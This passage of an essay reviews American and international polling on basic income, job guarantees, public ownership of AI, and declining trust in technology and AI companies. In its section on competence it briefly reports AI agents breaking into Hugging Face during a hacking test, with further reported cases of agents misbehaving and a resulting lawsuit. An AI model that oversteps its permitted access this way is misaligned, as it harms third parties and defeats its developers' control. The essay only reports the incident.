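About 22 percent of Americans both wanted the scheme and would have paid toward it. Marie Claire's *Can Guaranteed Income Help Americans Escape Poverty?* reports that support was 43 percent in 2019, but three-quarters of supporters would pay higher taxes, which makes about 32 percent. The 2019 survey also covered Britain and Canada, where roughly three in four people supported the idea. Both countries have more generous welfare than the United States, so the pattern within Europe, where support falls as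 welfare improves, doesn't hold among these three countries.

### What people want if machines do the work

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats, asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Joe Biden, published the results in late 2025 in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. Respondents most often said that every citizen should own an equal share of the machines. An even larger group wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Trump voters were somewhat more likely than Democrats to favour private ownership, but more of them favoured sharing.

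Respondents were much less enthusiastic about the free time. Young people and non-voters were the most likely to welcome the freedom to pursue their own interests, but fewer than 30 percent of them did. Most people thought jobs provide dignity and purpose, and they preferred a job guarantee to a UBI. Consistent Democratic voters were more inclined toward UBI than others, and middle-aged people were more evenly split.

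This is a strange combination of answers. If machines did almost all paid work, a job guarantee would have to employ tens of millions of people to do things machines could do, and those who wanted jobs for dignity and purpose might find little of either. Equal ownership would pay everyone an income without work, which is most of what a UBI does. Respondents may have pictured something closer to the present, with fewer office jobs and plenty of unmet need for carers. Ramamurti concludes that policymakers should work out what a job guarantee would look like if AI replaced millions of jobs.

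The result is similar outside the United States, though the evidence is thinner. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports on 1,041 people in 64 countries who chose between two futures in which AI handles most tasks. In the "Guaranteed Jobs Society", people had jobs with shorter hours and better conditions, while in the "Guaranteed Income Society", work was no longer central. Respondents preferred the jobs society by 52 percent to 39. It led in every region with enough respondents to judge, though only by 47 to 41 in North America. The sample came from an online recruitment service and two-thirds of it was under 35, so it can't represent any country. Because the jobs option included shorter hours, some who chose it may have wanted more leisure.

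*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries that varied what happened to jobs when firms adopted AI. People wanted the strictest rules when jobs disappeared and firms made no extra profit. Demand for strict rules fell sharply, on both the left and the right, when new jobs appeared alongside the losses. Many people who look hostile to AI at work may therefore object only when lost jobs aren't replaced.

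In October 2026, more than 7,300 American adults answered a survey for Axios and the polling firm CivicScience, and they expected AI to make the economy grow but not to add jobs (Berkowitz, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, 2026). In April 2026, Change Research asked registered voters what people should do to earn a living and feel a sense of purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work. Nearly a thousand answered in their own words, and *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) groups their replies. The most common suggestion was work that needs human contact, such as nursing and teaching. Republicans most often suggested skilled trades, though one Republican woman asked, "Are we all supposed to be landscapers?" Universal basic income came up about seven times as often among Democrats as among Republicans.

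In March 2026 Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 people which approach the government should prioritise to protect Americans from losing jobs to AI. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports that 54 percent chose "creating good-paying jobs", 17 percent chose giving people money directly to meet their basic needs, 15 percent wanted no intervention and 14 percent weren't sure. Among people who had voted for Kamala Harris, 21 percent chose direct payments, compared with 13 percent of Trump voters.

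A much larger Blue Rose survey tested 79 economic policies on 56,000 people. CSAIP, a group that works on ways to share the gains from AI, published it in August. Respondents read a very short argument for each policy and one against it, then had to support or oppose it with no undecided option. Net support is the percentage in favour minus the percentage against. In CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), 61 of the 79 policies had positive net support, and the top dozen had at least 40 points. Since nobody could be undecided, a net 40 means

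share in favour = (100 + 40) ÷ 2 = 70 percent

Policies on jobs and training were significantly more popular than the other three groups, which covered taxes, ownership, and income support (including basic income). This agrees with the March result, though respondents judged each policy separately and could have supported all 79. CSAIP does not treat popularity as a recommendation, and it thinks some policies large enough to address the disruption will struggle to win public support.

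Kornbluh and Rodney (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from the *Milken-Harris Poll* than it supports. They report that 80 percent of Americans want the government to start preparing workforce transition programmes now, and conclude that workers want help, "not a check to sit it out". But someone who wants training may want an income as well, and wage insurance, one of the proposals they list as popular, is itself a cash payment.

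### Why basic income gets 17 percent in one poll and 62 in another

Polls between 2023 and 2026 put American support for something like a basic income at 17 to 62 percent. Opinion can't have changed that much, because high and low figures come from the same year.

The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, and the pollster Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,067 likely voters between 30 April and 4 May 2025. The question, printed in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), began with the statement that many economists expect AI to eliminate millions of jobs over the next decade. It then asked whether, if that happened, voters would support a programme that taxes big technology companies and gives every American "an income large enough to pay for basic necessities". Sixty-two percent supported the programme and 22 percent opposed it.

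Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, announced that 59 percent of voters would support a tax on AI companies to fund a UBI. Support for the same tax was 74 percent each for funding job training and a job creation programme, and 70 percent for funding better unemployment insurance. The announcement did not include the questions or the sample size.

In August 2025 the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, asked 1,121 adults about a universal basic income (UBI), which it described as a regular cash payment to every person "without work requirements or other conditions". The question did not mention AI or who would pay. In response, 23 percent were in favour, 46 percent were opposed and 29 percent were neither (AP-NORC, 2025). By contrast, Verasight's *More Americans support Universal Basic Income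 than oppose it* (2023) reports that 60 percent of 1,000 adults agreed with the federal government implementing a UBI. That question did not mention AI or a tax either.

| Poll | Who paid for it or ran it | Who would fund the income | Answers on offer | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports, spring 2025 | Heartland Institute, which opposes UBI | Big technology companies | Support, oppose, not sure | 62% |
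| Verasight, May 2023 | The pollster | Not stated | Agree, disagree | 60% |
| Data for Progress | A progressive group | AI companies | Support for each of several programmes | 59% |
| AP-NORC, August 2025 | University of Chicago | Not stated | Favour, oppose, neither | 23% |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | A firm that works mainly for Democrats | Not stated | Jobs, income, neither, not sure | 17% |

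Blue Rose's 17 percent is the easiest to reconcile with the high figures, because a forced-choice question counts only people's favourite. Imagine 100 voters, of whom 50 like both a job programme and a basic income, 24 like only the job programme, 9 like only the basic income and 17 like neither. If a pollster asks about each programme separately, 74 support the jobs and 59 support the income, as in the Data for Progress poll. Now the pollster makes them choose, and four in five of those who like both pick the jobs:

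jobs = 24 + 40 = 64

income = 9 + 10 = 19

neither = 17

Basic income has lost 40 supporters, although nobody's opinion of it has worsened. The result is close to Blue Rose's, apart from the 14 percent who weren't sure. The description "good-paying" probably helped the jobs option too, since the other option provided only enough money for basic needs.

AP-NORC's 23 percent needs another explanation, because the survey offered respondents no rival programme. The neutral answer, which 29 percent chose, explains part of it, but support would have reached only 52 percent even if all of them had been in favour. The phrase about work requirements probably matters a good deal, because it prompts respondents to think of the reciprocity objection. In the same survey, 55 percent wanted working-age adults to prove they were working or looking for work to keep Medicaid, the public health insurance for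 people on low incomes. Yet 54 percent thought the government spent too little on people in need. Respondents were willing to help the poor, but many wanted conditions attached.

The job losses in Heartland's question may have raised support by making a basic income a remedy for people who could not find work, to whom the reciprocity objection doesn't apply. But Gallup's 2018 question also mentioned jobs lost to AI and got only 48 percent support, so job losses alone don't explain Heartland's 62 percent. Heartland's question also named someone else to pay, and Gallup found that supporters were much keener on taxing companies than themselves. Some of the 62 percent may therefore have been opposing big technology companies more than supporting a basic income.

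Verasight's 60 percent is harder to explain, because its question had neither feature. Respondents could only agree or disagree, and people tend to agree with statements in polls. Verasight also added "guaranteed income" in brackets without mentioning that the money would be unconditional. The polls also differ in their samples and in whether they asked likely voters or all adults. Measuring how much each difference matters would require an experiment that gave different versions of one question to random parts of the same sample.

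Sponsors' policy preferences explain less of these poll results than might be expected. Heartland's researchers opposed a UBI even though their own poll found it popular, and argued in The Western Journal's *AI-Driven Job Loss Is Coming* that it would break the link between effort and reward. Data for Progress, from the other side of politics, got almost the same figure. But a high figure was useful to both sponsors. Heartland was warning conservatives, and an alarming figure strengthened the warning. Its researcher Jack McPherrin called 60 percent support among conservatives a "stunning development", as Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records.

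The polls asked different questions. About six in ten voters would accept a basic income if AI destroyed jobs and technology companies paid for it. Fewer than one in four adults favour unconditional payments to everybody when a poll describes them plainly and offers a neutral option. About one in six think the government should put cash ahead of new jobs.

Support for a job guarantee also shrinks when the alternative is self-reliance instead of a cash payment. Since the 1970s the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, has asked people to place themselves on a scale from having the government see to it that everyone has a job and a good standard of living to having it let each person get ahead on their own. Usually only about a quarter to a third have leaned toward the first position.

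### Who should own AI and who should pay

Public ownership of AI companies has polled better than basic income has in most surveys. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reports that 69 percent of the 1,690 adults Verasight polled in the summer of 2026 favoured moving half of AI companies' stock into a public wealth fund, as Sanders's bill would do. Verasight's chief executive, Ben Leff, said in InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* that support for sharing the gains was bipartisan. Respondents did not have to weigh the objections The Next Web lists, including property rights and the risk of deterring investment. In CSAIP's survey, whose respondents read an argument against each policy, ownership plans did worse than job programmes.

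Many Americans also want AI companies to pay for the jobs AI eliminates. In Blue Rose's March survey, 55 percent thought technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should bear the cost of the jobs it eliminates, while 24 percent would let them earn whatever the market allows. Trump voters agreed by 46 percent to 30. Asked how to fund a programme for workers, 49 percent preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, and 27 percent preferred a tax on fortunes above $50 million. The New Republic reports that working-class Americans, in a poll for the advocacy group Working Families Power, wanted a large retraining programme funded partly by corporations that replace workers with AI.

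Calling the payment a dividend may weaken the objection to money without work. In June 2026 Verasight gave 1,000 adults seven ideas for AI policy and let them choose as many as they liked. *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that the most popular, at 39.9 percent, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for all Americans. Free retraining got 37.3 percent and easier unemployment benefits 36.3 percent. Those gaps could be due to chance, but a payment to everybody did at least as well as retraining, which it had trailed badly in the Data for Progress poll. This is what one would expect from Elizabeth Anderson's remark about Alaska, that people see the oil payments as income from property.

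The Collective Intelligence Project asked people why the world should share AI's benefits. The most common reason, given by 46 percent, was that AI is built on shared human knowledge, while 32 percent saw the money as compensation for lost jobs. On the shared-knowledge view, people have a claim whether or not they work, much like White's newcomers who find machines on an island.

Asked what they would want for their own communities if AI automated many local jobs, 57 percent of the same respondents chose free public services, as Bastani does, and 10 percent chose cash. But 67 percent wanted a global AI fund to send cash straight to people. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to run them, since 56 percent distrusted their own government. A simpler possibility is that people think of their own clinic when asked about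 local job losses, and of corrupt officials in distant countries when asked about a global fund.

### The wish to keep a job

In a 1955 study, Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss found that 80 percent of 401 employed American men would keep working if they inherited enough to live comfortably. The General Social Survey, which has questioned representative samples of Americans since the early 1970s, asks workers whether they would keep working if they had enough money to live as comfortably as they liked for the rest of their lives. Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters have said they would, with the highest figures around 1980.

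Surveys in other countries usually ask whether people agree that they would enjoy a paid job even if they did not need the money. In Britain, 49 percent agreed in 2005 and 62 percent in 2015. People tend to agree with statements like this, so the British and American figures are not comparable, but changes within one country are informative.

These answers are an objection to an economy with no jobs at all, but not to a post-work economy in which jobs are optional. Someone who would keep her job after a windfall wants work that she is free to leave, which such an economy would offer her. The question also doesn't cover hours, so a bookkeeper who would cut down to one day a week counts the same as one who would change nothing.

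### Shorter hours

People like more free time when they lose no pay for it. A Data for Progress survey found that 79 percent of voters favoured requiring two weeks' paid time off for all full-time workers, according to Forward Kentucky's *Voters support a progressive agenda focused on lowering costs*. In 2023, 77 percent of American workers told Gallup and Bentley University that a four-day, forty-hour week would be good for their well-being, but that schedule means four ten-hour days and no extra leisure.

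People's answers change when more leisure means less pay. In an international survey from 1989, about a third of American employees wanted to work more hours for more money, and only about 6 percent wanted fewer hours for less money. West Germans already worked less, yet only about one in seven wanted longer hours and one in ten wanted shorter ones. People seem to adjust their wishes to the hours they are used to. In 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project found a similar split by income. Respondents in richer regions preferred less work to more money, while those in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa leaned heavily toward higher earnings.

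Asking people about their own hours and pay may understate their wish for leisure. If people work long hours partly to keep up with their colleagues, someone who would refuse to cut their own hours might still vote for a law that cut everyone's. In March 2012 the Swiss voted on a similar measure, which would have raised the legal minimum of paid holiday from four weeks to six. Two-thirds voted against it, after employers had warned that it would lead to job losses.

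King's College London reported in 2023 that 43 percent of people in Britain thought it would be good if people placed less importance on work, up from 26 percent in 1981. Britons also became more likely to say they would enjoy having a job even if they didn't need one, so many apparently want a job that takes up less of their lives.

### Whether the wish to work would last

Kjetil van der Wel and Knut Halvorsen compared 18 European countries and found that employment commitment was higher where governments spent more on welfare and on helping people into work. Ingrid Esser had reached a similar conclusion for a smaller group of rich countries. These findings are evidence against the idea, suggested by Cholbi's argument about adaptive preferences, that people want jobs only because they have always needed them. If that were so, the wish for a job should be weaker where people need jobs less.

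This is good evidence that financial security alone doesn't end people's wish to work, but it doesn't show that the wish is a permanent part of human nature. Countries with generous welfare also tend to have better jobs, which more people would want to keep. Attitudes to work may also affect welfare, because voters who expect their neighbours to work are more willing to pay for generous benefits. And even in Norway, most benefits assume that a healthy adult will look for a job, so nobody there has grown up in a society without that expectation.

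People's own jobs affect their answers too. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, respondents who were short of money generally preferred guaranteed jobs, but those who were also dissatisfied with their work were about evenly split. Only 27 percent of all respondents had a job that met their own definition of a good one, although 67 percent thought their job made a meaningful contribution to the world. The "Guaranteed Jobs Society" came with better conditions, so many of those who chose it may have wanted a better job than any they had had.

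Their reasons also varied by culture. Some who preferred jobs argued that a guaranteed income would breed laziness and decadence, and 75 percent of Indonesian participants agreed, against 10 percent of Buddhists. The subgroups in a survey of 1,041 people are small, so these figures are imprecise, but a gap that wide suggests that people partly learn the fear of idleness. Participants were less divided over freedom, dignity and security, the reasons others gave for preferring an income.

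Retirement gives some idea of how fast such attitudes can change. Many working men in 1930 would probably have told a pollster that they did not want to spend their last fifteen or twenty years without a job. Pensions made it possible to stop, and within two generations it was normal for a man of seventy not to work. A much smaller share of American men over 65 work now than in 1930, although they are healthier. A secure income might not change attitudes as much among the young.

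## How trust in technology companies fell, 2015 to 2026

In a Pew Research Center phone survey in autumn 2015, 71 percent of Americans said technology companies were good for the country, compared with 63 percent for colleges and 61 percent for churches. When Pew asked again in July 2019, the figure for technology companies had fallen to 50 percent.

### What the repeated questions found

Comparing the 71 percent of people who viewed technology companies positively in 2015 with the 53 percent who did in January 2024 mixes a change in opinion with a change in survey method. Pew Research Center's *From Businesses and Banks to Colleges and Churches* (2024) gives the whole series. A week after its 2019 phone survey, Pew put the same question to an online panel, and 58 percent answered positively. On the phone, 13 percent had volunteered that technology companies' effect was neutral or mixed.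 The online form offered only positive and negative, so some people with that view probably chose positive. The online figure fell to 49 percent in October 2022 and recovered to 53 percent in January 2024.

Americans already disliked big business in 2015, and by 2019 technology companies had lost most of their exemption from that dislike. Over those years the positive share for banks and for large corporations moved by only one point each. After 2019 all three declined. In the online series, banks lost 12 points by 2024, large corporations 7 and technology companies 5.

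The public relations firm Edelman surveys 28 countries online every autumn and publishes the results the next year. It asks how much people trust businesses in the technology industry "to do what is right" on a nine-point scale, and counts the top four points as trust. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) reports that American trust fell from 73 percent in 2015 to 63 percent in 2025. But the average across countries rose 2 points over the same decade, according to *Trust and the Crisis of Grievance* (2025). Countries with statistically reliable falls included the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. In the next survey, of 33,938 people in October and November 2025, the global figure fell 3 points to 73 percent, although trust in business as a whole rose (*Trust Amid Insularity*, 2026).

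Axios' *Trust in tech erodes along partisan, economic lines* (2022) gives a much larger American fall from Edelman's data, 24 points in the decade to 2022. Trust probably recovered partly after 2022, as it did in Pew's online series. Without any recovery, both figures could be right only if trust had been at least 87 percent (63 + 24) around 2012.

Since 2023 Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The question covers banks and hospitals as well as technology companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 percent now trust businesses "a lot" or "some", a little less than in 2025 but more than in 2023 or 2024. Among people under 30, the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent in a year.

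| Question | Who answered | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies have a positive effect on the country (phone) | US adults | 71% in 2015 | 50% in July 2019 |
| The same question (online) | US adults | 58% in summer 2019 | 53% in January 2024 |
| Trust technology businesses to do what is right | US adults | 73% in 2015 | 63% in 2025 |
| The same question | Adults in 28 countries | 76% in 2025 | 73% in 2026 |
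| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | US adults | 31% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |
| The same question | Americans aged 18 to 29 | 30% in 2025 | 20% in 2026 |

The most recent poll of trust in AI's makers is also one of the lowest. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 45 percent of American adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent had "not so much", and only 3 percent had a lot. The gap between Edelman's 63 percent and Quinnipiac's 24 percent does not measure a fall in trust, because Edelman asked about a whole industry, including the makers of phones and laptops. Even in Edelman's own surveys, trust in AI companies is much lower than trust in technology as a whole, at 56 percent against 76 percent globally in 2025. People may also judge a company's leaders more harshly than the company.

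Some of this distrust is shallow. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents surveys by the polling firm Morning Consult in which about three-quarters of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic or of xAI, or had not heard of them. When 1,048 adults saw a list of statements about AI companies in May, 12 percent agreed that the leaders were generally credible and trustworthy, and 28 percent agreed that untrustworthy people ran the companies. Most chose neither. A direct question like Quinnipiac's makes people choose, and most side against the leaders.

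### Competence

Few people seem to distrust technology companies because they think the products don't work. On Edelman's net competence score, where zero means as many good ratings as bad, technology scored 23 in 2025, ahead of food and drink at 15 and health at 10. The World Economic Forum's *Tech leads all sectors on trust, but will it last?* (2022), which draws on Edelman's data, attributes the industry's troubles to unmet expectations about leadership and social impact, not to failures of the technology. That conclusion suits Edelman, which advises companies on their reputations, but Gallup's results point the same way. Americans still think AI does worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, but the share who think so fell by 7 points for driving and 5 for medical advice.

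A company can also be incompetent by losing control of a product that works well. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in August that about 700 agents took part. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

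These events probably explain little of the distrust. In Quinnipiac's September poll, taken after public warnings about rogue agents, 53 percent of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, nearly the same share as in its March poll, before the break-in. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose agents acting on their own. The lawsuit came nearly seven weeks after the September poll, so any effect would show up only in later surveys.

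### Honesty

UPI (2019) linked the fall in Pew's phone series to scandals such as the one that broke in 2018 over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Pew did not ask its question between 2015 and 2019, so the series cannot show whether opinion had already turned before the scandal, for instance over false news during the 2016 election.

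Social media did hurt the industry's reputation, though. In 2018, 72 percent of Americans thought it likely that social media sites deliberately censored political views they disliked, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact* (2019). Republicans' opinion of technology companies fell another 20 points between 2019 and 2021, a period in which the largest platforms suspended Donald Trump's accounts. Democrats' opinion hardly changed. Edelman told Axios in 2022 that trust in the sector was nearly 10 points lower in rich countries when people counted social media as part of it. In 2026, social media was still the least trusted of the 17 industries in Edelman's survey, at 50 percent.

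AI companies face similar complaints. In the Morning Consult survey, 39 percent of respondents said people had used the companies' products to spread misinformation, which was the most common criticism. A third thought the companies played down legitimate concerns about risk, and 13 percent thought they were open about their products' limits.

Americans are especially sceptical of reassurance about jobs. On 10 March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 2,716 people how much they trusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses. Sixty-seven percent distrusted these leaders and 26 percent trusted them. The question covered both executives and politicians, so some respondents may have been thinking mainly of politicians. In the Morning Consult survey, people who distrusted the federal government to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who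 trusted it by 28 points, compared with 14 points for AI companies.

### Sharing the gains

Blue Rose also found that 56 percent of respondents distrusted leaders who say that AI will make the economy more productive in a way that benefits everyone. Some may doubt that AI will raise productivity at all, but more probably expect it to and doubt that everyone would benefit, since Americans surveyed by Axios and CivicScience expected AI to make the economy grow without adding jobs.

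Executives have done much to encourage this doubt. In an interview in May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and Musk has told audiences that probably nobody will have a job. These forecasts may well be honest, but they mostly confirm an existing fear, since 79 percent of Americans in the Gallup survey already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years. Executives who deny the losses seem dishonest, but admitting them tells people that the companies will profit from replacing them.

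Some people inside the industry also seem to doubt that everyone will share the gains. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the journalist Jasmine Sun said that many people in AI think anyone without shares in a leading AI company will have no economic leverage. She thinks this belief helps to explain why so much talent goes to a few companies. The commitment problem would suggest the same conclusion, and these workers want to own shares in the companies before AI replaces them.

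Richer Americans trust AI companies more than poorer Americans do. In the Morning Consult survey, Americans with household incomes above $100,000 trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly by a margin of 11 points, while those with incomes below $50,000 distrusted them by 22 points. Richer people may be more trusting because they expect to gain from AI, but they also trust most institutions more. In Edelman's 2026 survey, average trust in business, government, the media and charities was 62 percent among the richest quarter of Americans and 33 percent among the poorest quarter.

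### AI populism

Sun (2026), in *AI populism's warning shots*, calls this mood AI populism. She defines it as a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted" as well as a technology. People who hold it think that out-of-touch billionaires make AI and push it on an unwilling public to lay off workers and watch everyone else. Whether ChatGPT is useful hardly matters to them, so an AI populist might use a chatbot to plan a holiday and still try to stop a data centre from opening in her county.

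Sun draws partly on the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who argues that people's view of a technology depends on what it does to their income. The telescope let astronomers do something new and threatened few livelihoods, but the power loom replaced weavers. Most people can't influence AI companies or the officials who oversee them, so Sun thinks they use whatever leverage they have, often at planning meetings. Telling a displaced cab driver that the economy has gained overall won't persuade him. She expects the anger to grow unless politicians agree on a "grand bargain" that redistributes the gains, though she says she doesn't know what it would contain.

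Brian Merchant, who has written a history of the Luddites, thinks the term "AI populism" makes too much of AI. In a passage quoted in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* (2026), he says most people see AI as an extension of an already unequal system, and that "AI populism" is just populism. Polling by Blue Rose provides good evidence for this. In December 2025, 64 percent of Americans said things in the country were rigged for the elite, in response to a question that didn't mention AI. Blue Rose also found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had risen faster than any other issue in a year. The Talking Points Memo essay *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* offers a guess about why polls on AI are so negative, which is that AI may have become a symbol of a society in which a few billionaires make the big decisions.

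If Merchant is right, a fairer economy would remove much of the hostility to AI. If Sun is right, some of it would remain because people would still object to having had no say. But both think the hostility is mainly about who has power, and the surveys fit both accounts.

Sun wrote her essay after two attacks on Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. ABC News' *Man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026) reports the first. Police said a man threw an incendiary device that set fire to a gate at about 4 a.m. on 10 April. Nobody was hurt. An hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly threatening to burn the building down. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. Two days after the fire, someone allegedly fired shots at the house. Police arrested two people and found no evidence that the incidents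 were connected.

The fire is a doubtful example of AI populism. Fortune (2026) reports that the suspect had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction", which is a fear more about the technology than about who gets the money. Sun notes that he had also called AI executives psychopaths who were gambling with other people's children, so he seems to have resented them as well. His lawyer said he was in an acute mental health crisis, while the district attorney said she had no evidence of a mental health problem. The court had not settled the question by July, when a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A case Sun reports from Indiana fits her account better. A local councilman who had approved a data centre woke to gunfire at his house and found a note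 that read "NO DATA CENTERS".

### Where trust is higher

Much of the world does not share this distrust. Morning Consult tracks net trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries, meaning the percentage of people who trust it minus the percentage who don't. Nigeria scored 80 in the spring of 2026, India 73 and Brazil 56. The United States scored 18, Britain 11 and Canada 3. Over the previous year, trust rose in Indonesia, India, Brazil and most of the other countries with a reported trend, and fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia. Morning Consult gives no figure for China, but Edelman found in 2025 that 72 percent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans.

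These gaps are too wide to come from sampling alone, though online surveys in poorer countries overrepresent educated and urban people. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) attributes the rise in Chinese trust to tight control of information and a limited free press. But censorship can't explain the results in Brazil, and it probably can't explain those in India.

A better explanation may be people's experience of economic change. In Edelman's latest survey, 56 percent of people in China and 53 percent in India thought the next generation would be better off, compared with 21 percent in the United States and 6 percent in France. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* argues that the Chinese trust their leaders to share AI's benefits because living standards have risen so much since 1979, while workers in English-speaking countries remember decades in which the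 gains went to others. Trust in government may matter too, since people who expect a competent state to step in have less reason to worry about a company's intentions. Only 31 percent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in a survey that Stanford HAI cites, while 81 percent of Singaporeans trust theirs. But people in countries with growing economies and trusted governments also tend to rate nearly every institution highly, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is specific to technology companies. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) also found Brazil and China embracing more use of AI while the United States, Britain and Germany resisted it.

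### Using products without trusting the makers

More Americans are using AI chatbots despite their distrust. The share who said they used them rose from 31 percent in May 2024 to 49 percent in April 2026, according to Laughlin. Average net trust in ten leading AI brands rose from about 6 points in January 2025 to 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 while use kept growing. Laughlin connects the decline with news of layoffs that companies attributed to AI, and of chatbots that harmed users' mental health or privacy.

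AI companies and their advisers argue that people will come to trust AI as they get used to it. Japan fits this argument: the shares of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each rose by about 15 percentage points in a year, and trust rose with use. The American record suggests that experience is not enough, and Gemini was the only leading brand to gain much trust in the United States over the same year. Even in Japan, rising trust may have increased use as much as use increased trust.

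Using AI also teaches people only part of what they need to know. A woman who uses a chatbot every day to write to her landlord learns whether it writes good letters, but not whether its maker will share the profits if it takes over her job. This may be why more Americans trust themselves to use AI responsibly than trust any company.

Richard Edelman (2025), who runs the public relations firm Edelman, goes further, arguing that companies earn trust through what they do, such as training workers. His firm's latest survey gives this some support. In it, 76 percent of American employees trusted their own employer to do what is right, while 54 percent of Americans trusted business in general. Workers can see whether their employer pays on time and trains them. But part of that gap must come from people leaving employers they distrust, and few Americans have ever worked for an AI company.

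## Whether distrust of the makers makes people less willing to accept automation

Americans came to distrust technology companies over the same years in which many of them turned against AI. The distrust may have caused the opposition to AI, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. There is an older precedent for such a link in the Luddites, whose quarrel was partly with the men who owned the textile machines.

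The warehouse picker who would gladly live on a monthly payment, and who strikes against the robots because she doesn't believe the company will share the money, shows what the claim would mean for one person. For it to be true of the public, four things must hold:

1. People distrust the companies that make or own the machines.
2. Because of this distrust, they expect to lose out when the machines arrive.
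3. Because they expect to lose out, they are less willing to accept the machines.
4. They act on their unwillingness, for instance by striking, voting or blocking a building.

Ordinary surveys have shown that people distrust the companies. It is harder to show that distrust changes what people expect from automation, because that takes an experiment that raises or lowers trust itself. Vignettes and conjoint experiments can vary the described results of automation to test whether expectations change acceptance. Studying action requires records of what people did, because people can easily give a survey answer without acting on it. Researchers have good evidence that expected results affect acceptance, some evidence on action, and very little on whether distrust shapes expectations.

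### Trust and support for slowing AI

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The survey measured trust in AI companies by asking how far people trusted them, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators could control it. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, statements in favour of slowing AI development and of banning its most advanced forms.

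People who trusted the companies more wanted fewer restrictions. The researchers compared people with similar backgrounds and politics who had equal trust in government and in AI technology itself. For each standard deviation of extra trust in the companies (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread, and here it was 1.83 points), support for slowing AI was lower by 0.27 standard deviations. One standard deviation of that support was 1.56 points, so

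difference in support = 0.27 × 1.56 ≈ 0.42 points on the seven-point scale

For bans the coefficient was 0.11, or about 0.18 points.

Both figures shrank when the researchers also controlled for how risky people thought AI was. The coefficient for slowing AI fell to 0.14, and the one for bans became too small to distinguish from chance. The better estimate depends on which attitude came first. If distrust of the companies makes people see AI as riskier, then controlling for perceived risk removes part of the effect of distrust, and 0.27 is the better estimate. But people may decide first that AI is dangerous and then distrust whoever builds it. In that case, the sense of danger explains much of the link, and even 0.14 may be too high. The survey asked all these questions at once, so it can't show which attitude came first, and Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for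 causes.

Their questions also leave out the picker's complaint about whether the companies would share the gains, covering only safety and control. The policies concern AI development in general rather than machines that replace workers.

A larger and more recent survey found no such link. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People who trusted technology firms were about as likely as anyone else to agree that AI requires regulation. This conflicts with the American result less than it seems to, because someone can trust Google and still want rules for it, as most people do with airlines. Lundgren and Tallberg also controlled for how risky people thought AI was, which had weakened the link in the American data too.

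The same survey included a conjoint experiment in which people chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. On average, proposals for government control did only about three percentage points better than proposals for private self-regulation, and for AI in the workplace people had no clear preference. If distrust of the companies were a main source of resistance to automation at work, people would probably want someone else in charge there, though they may distrust governments just as much. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs preferred government control to self-regulation more strongly than everyone else did. That fits poorly with the idea of AI populism, in which ordinary people resent what an elite imposes on them, though the researchers describe this comparison as exploratory.

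### Edelman's five-country poll

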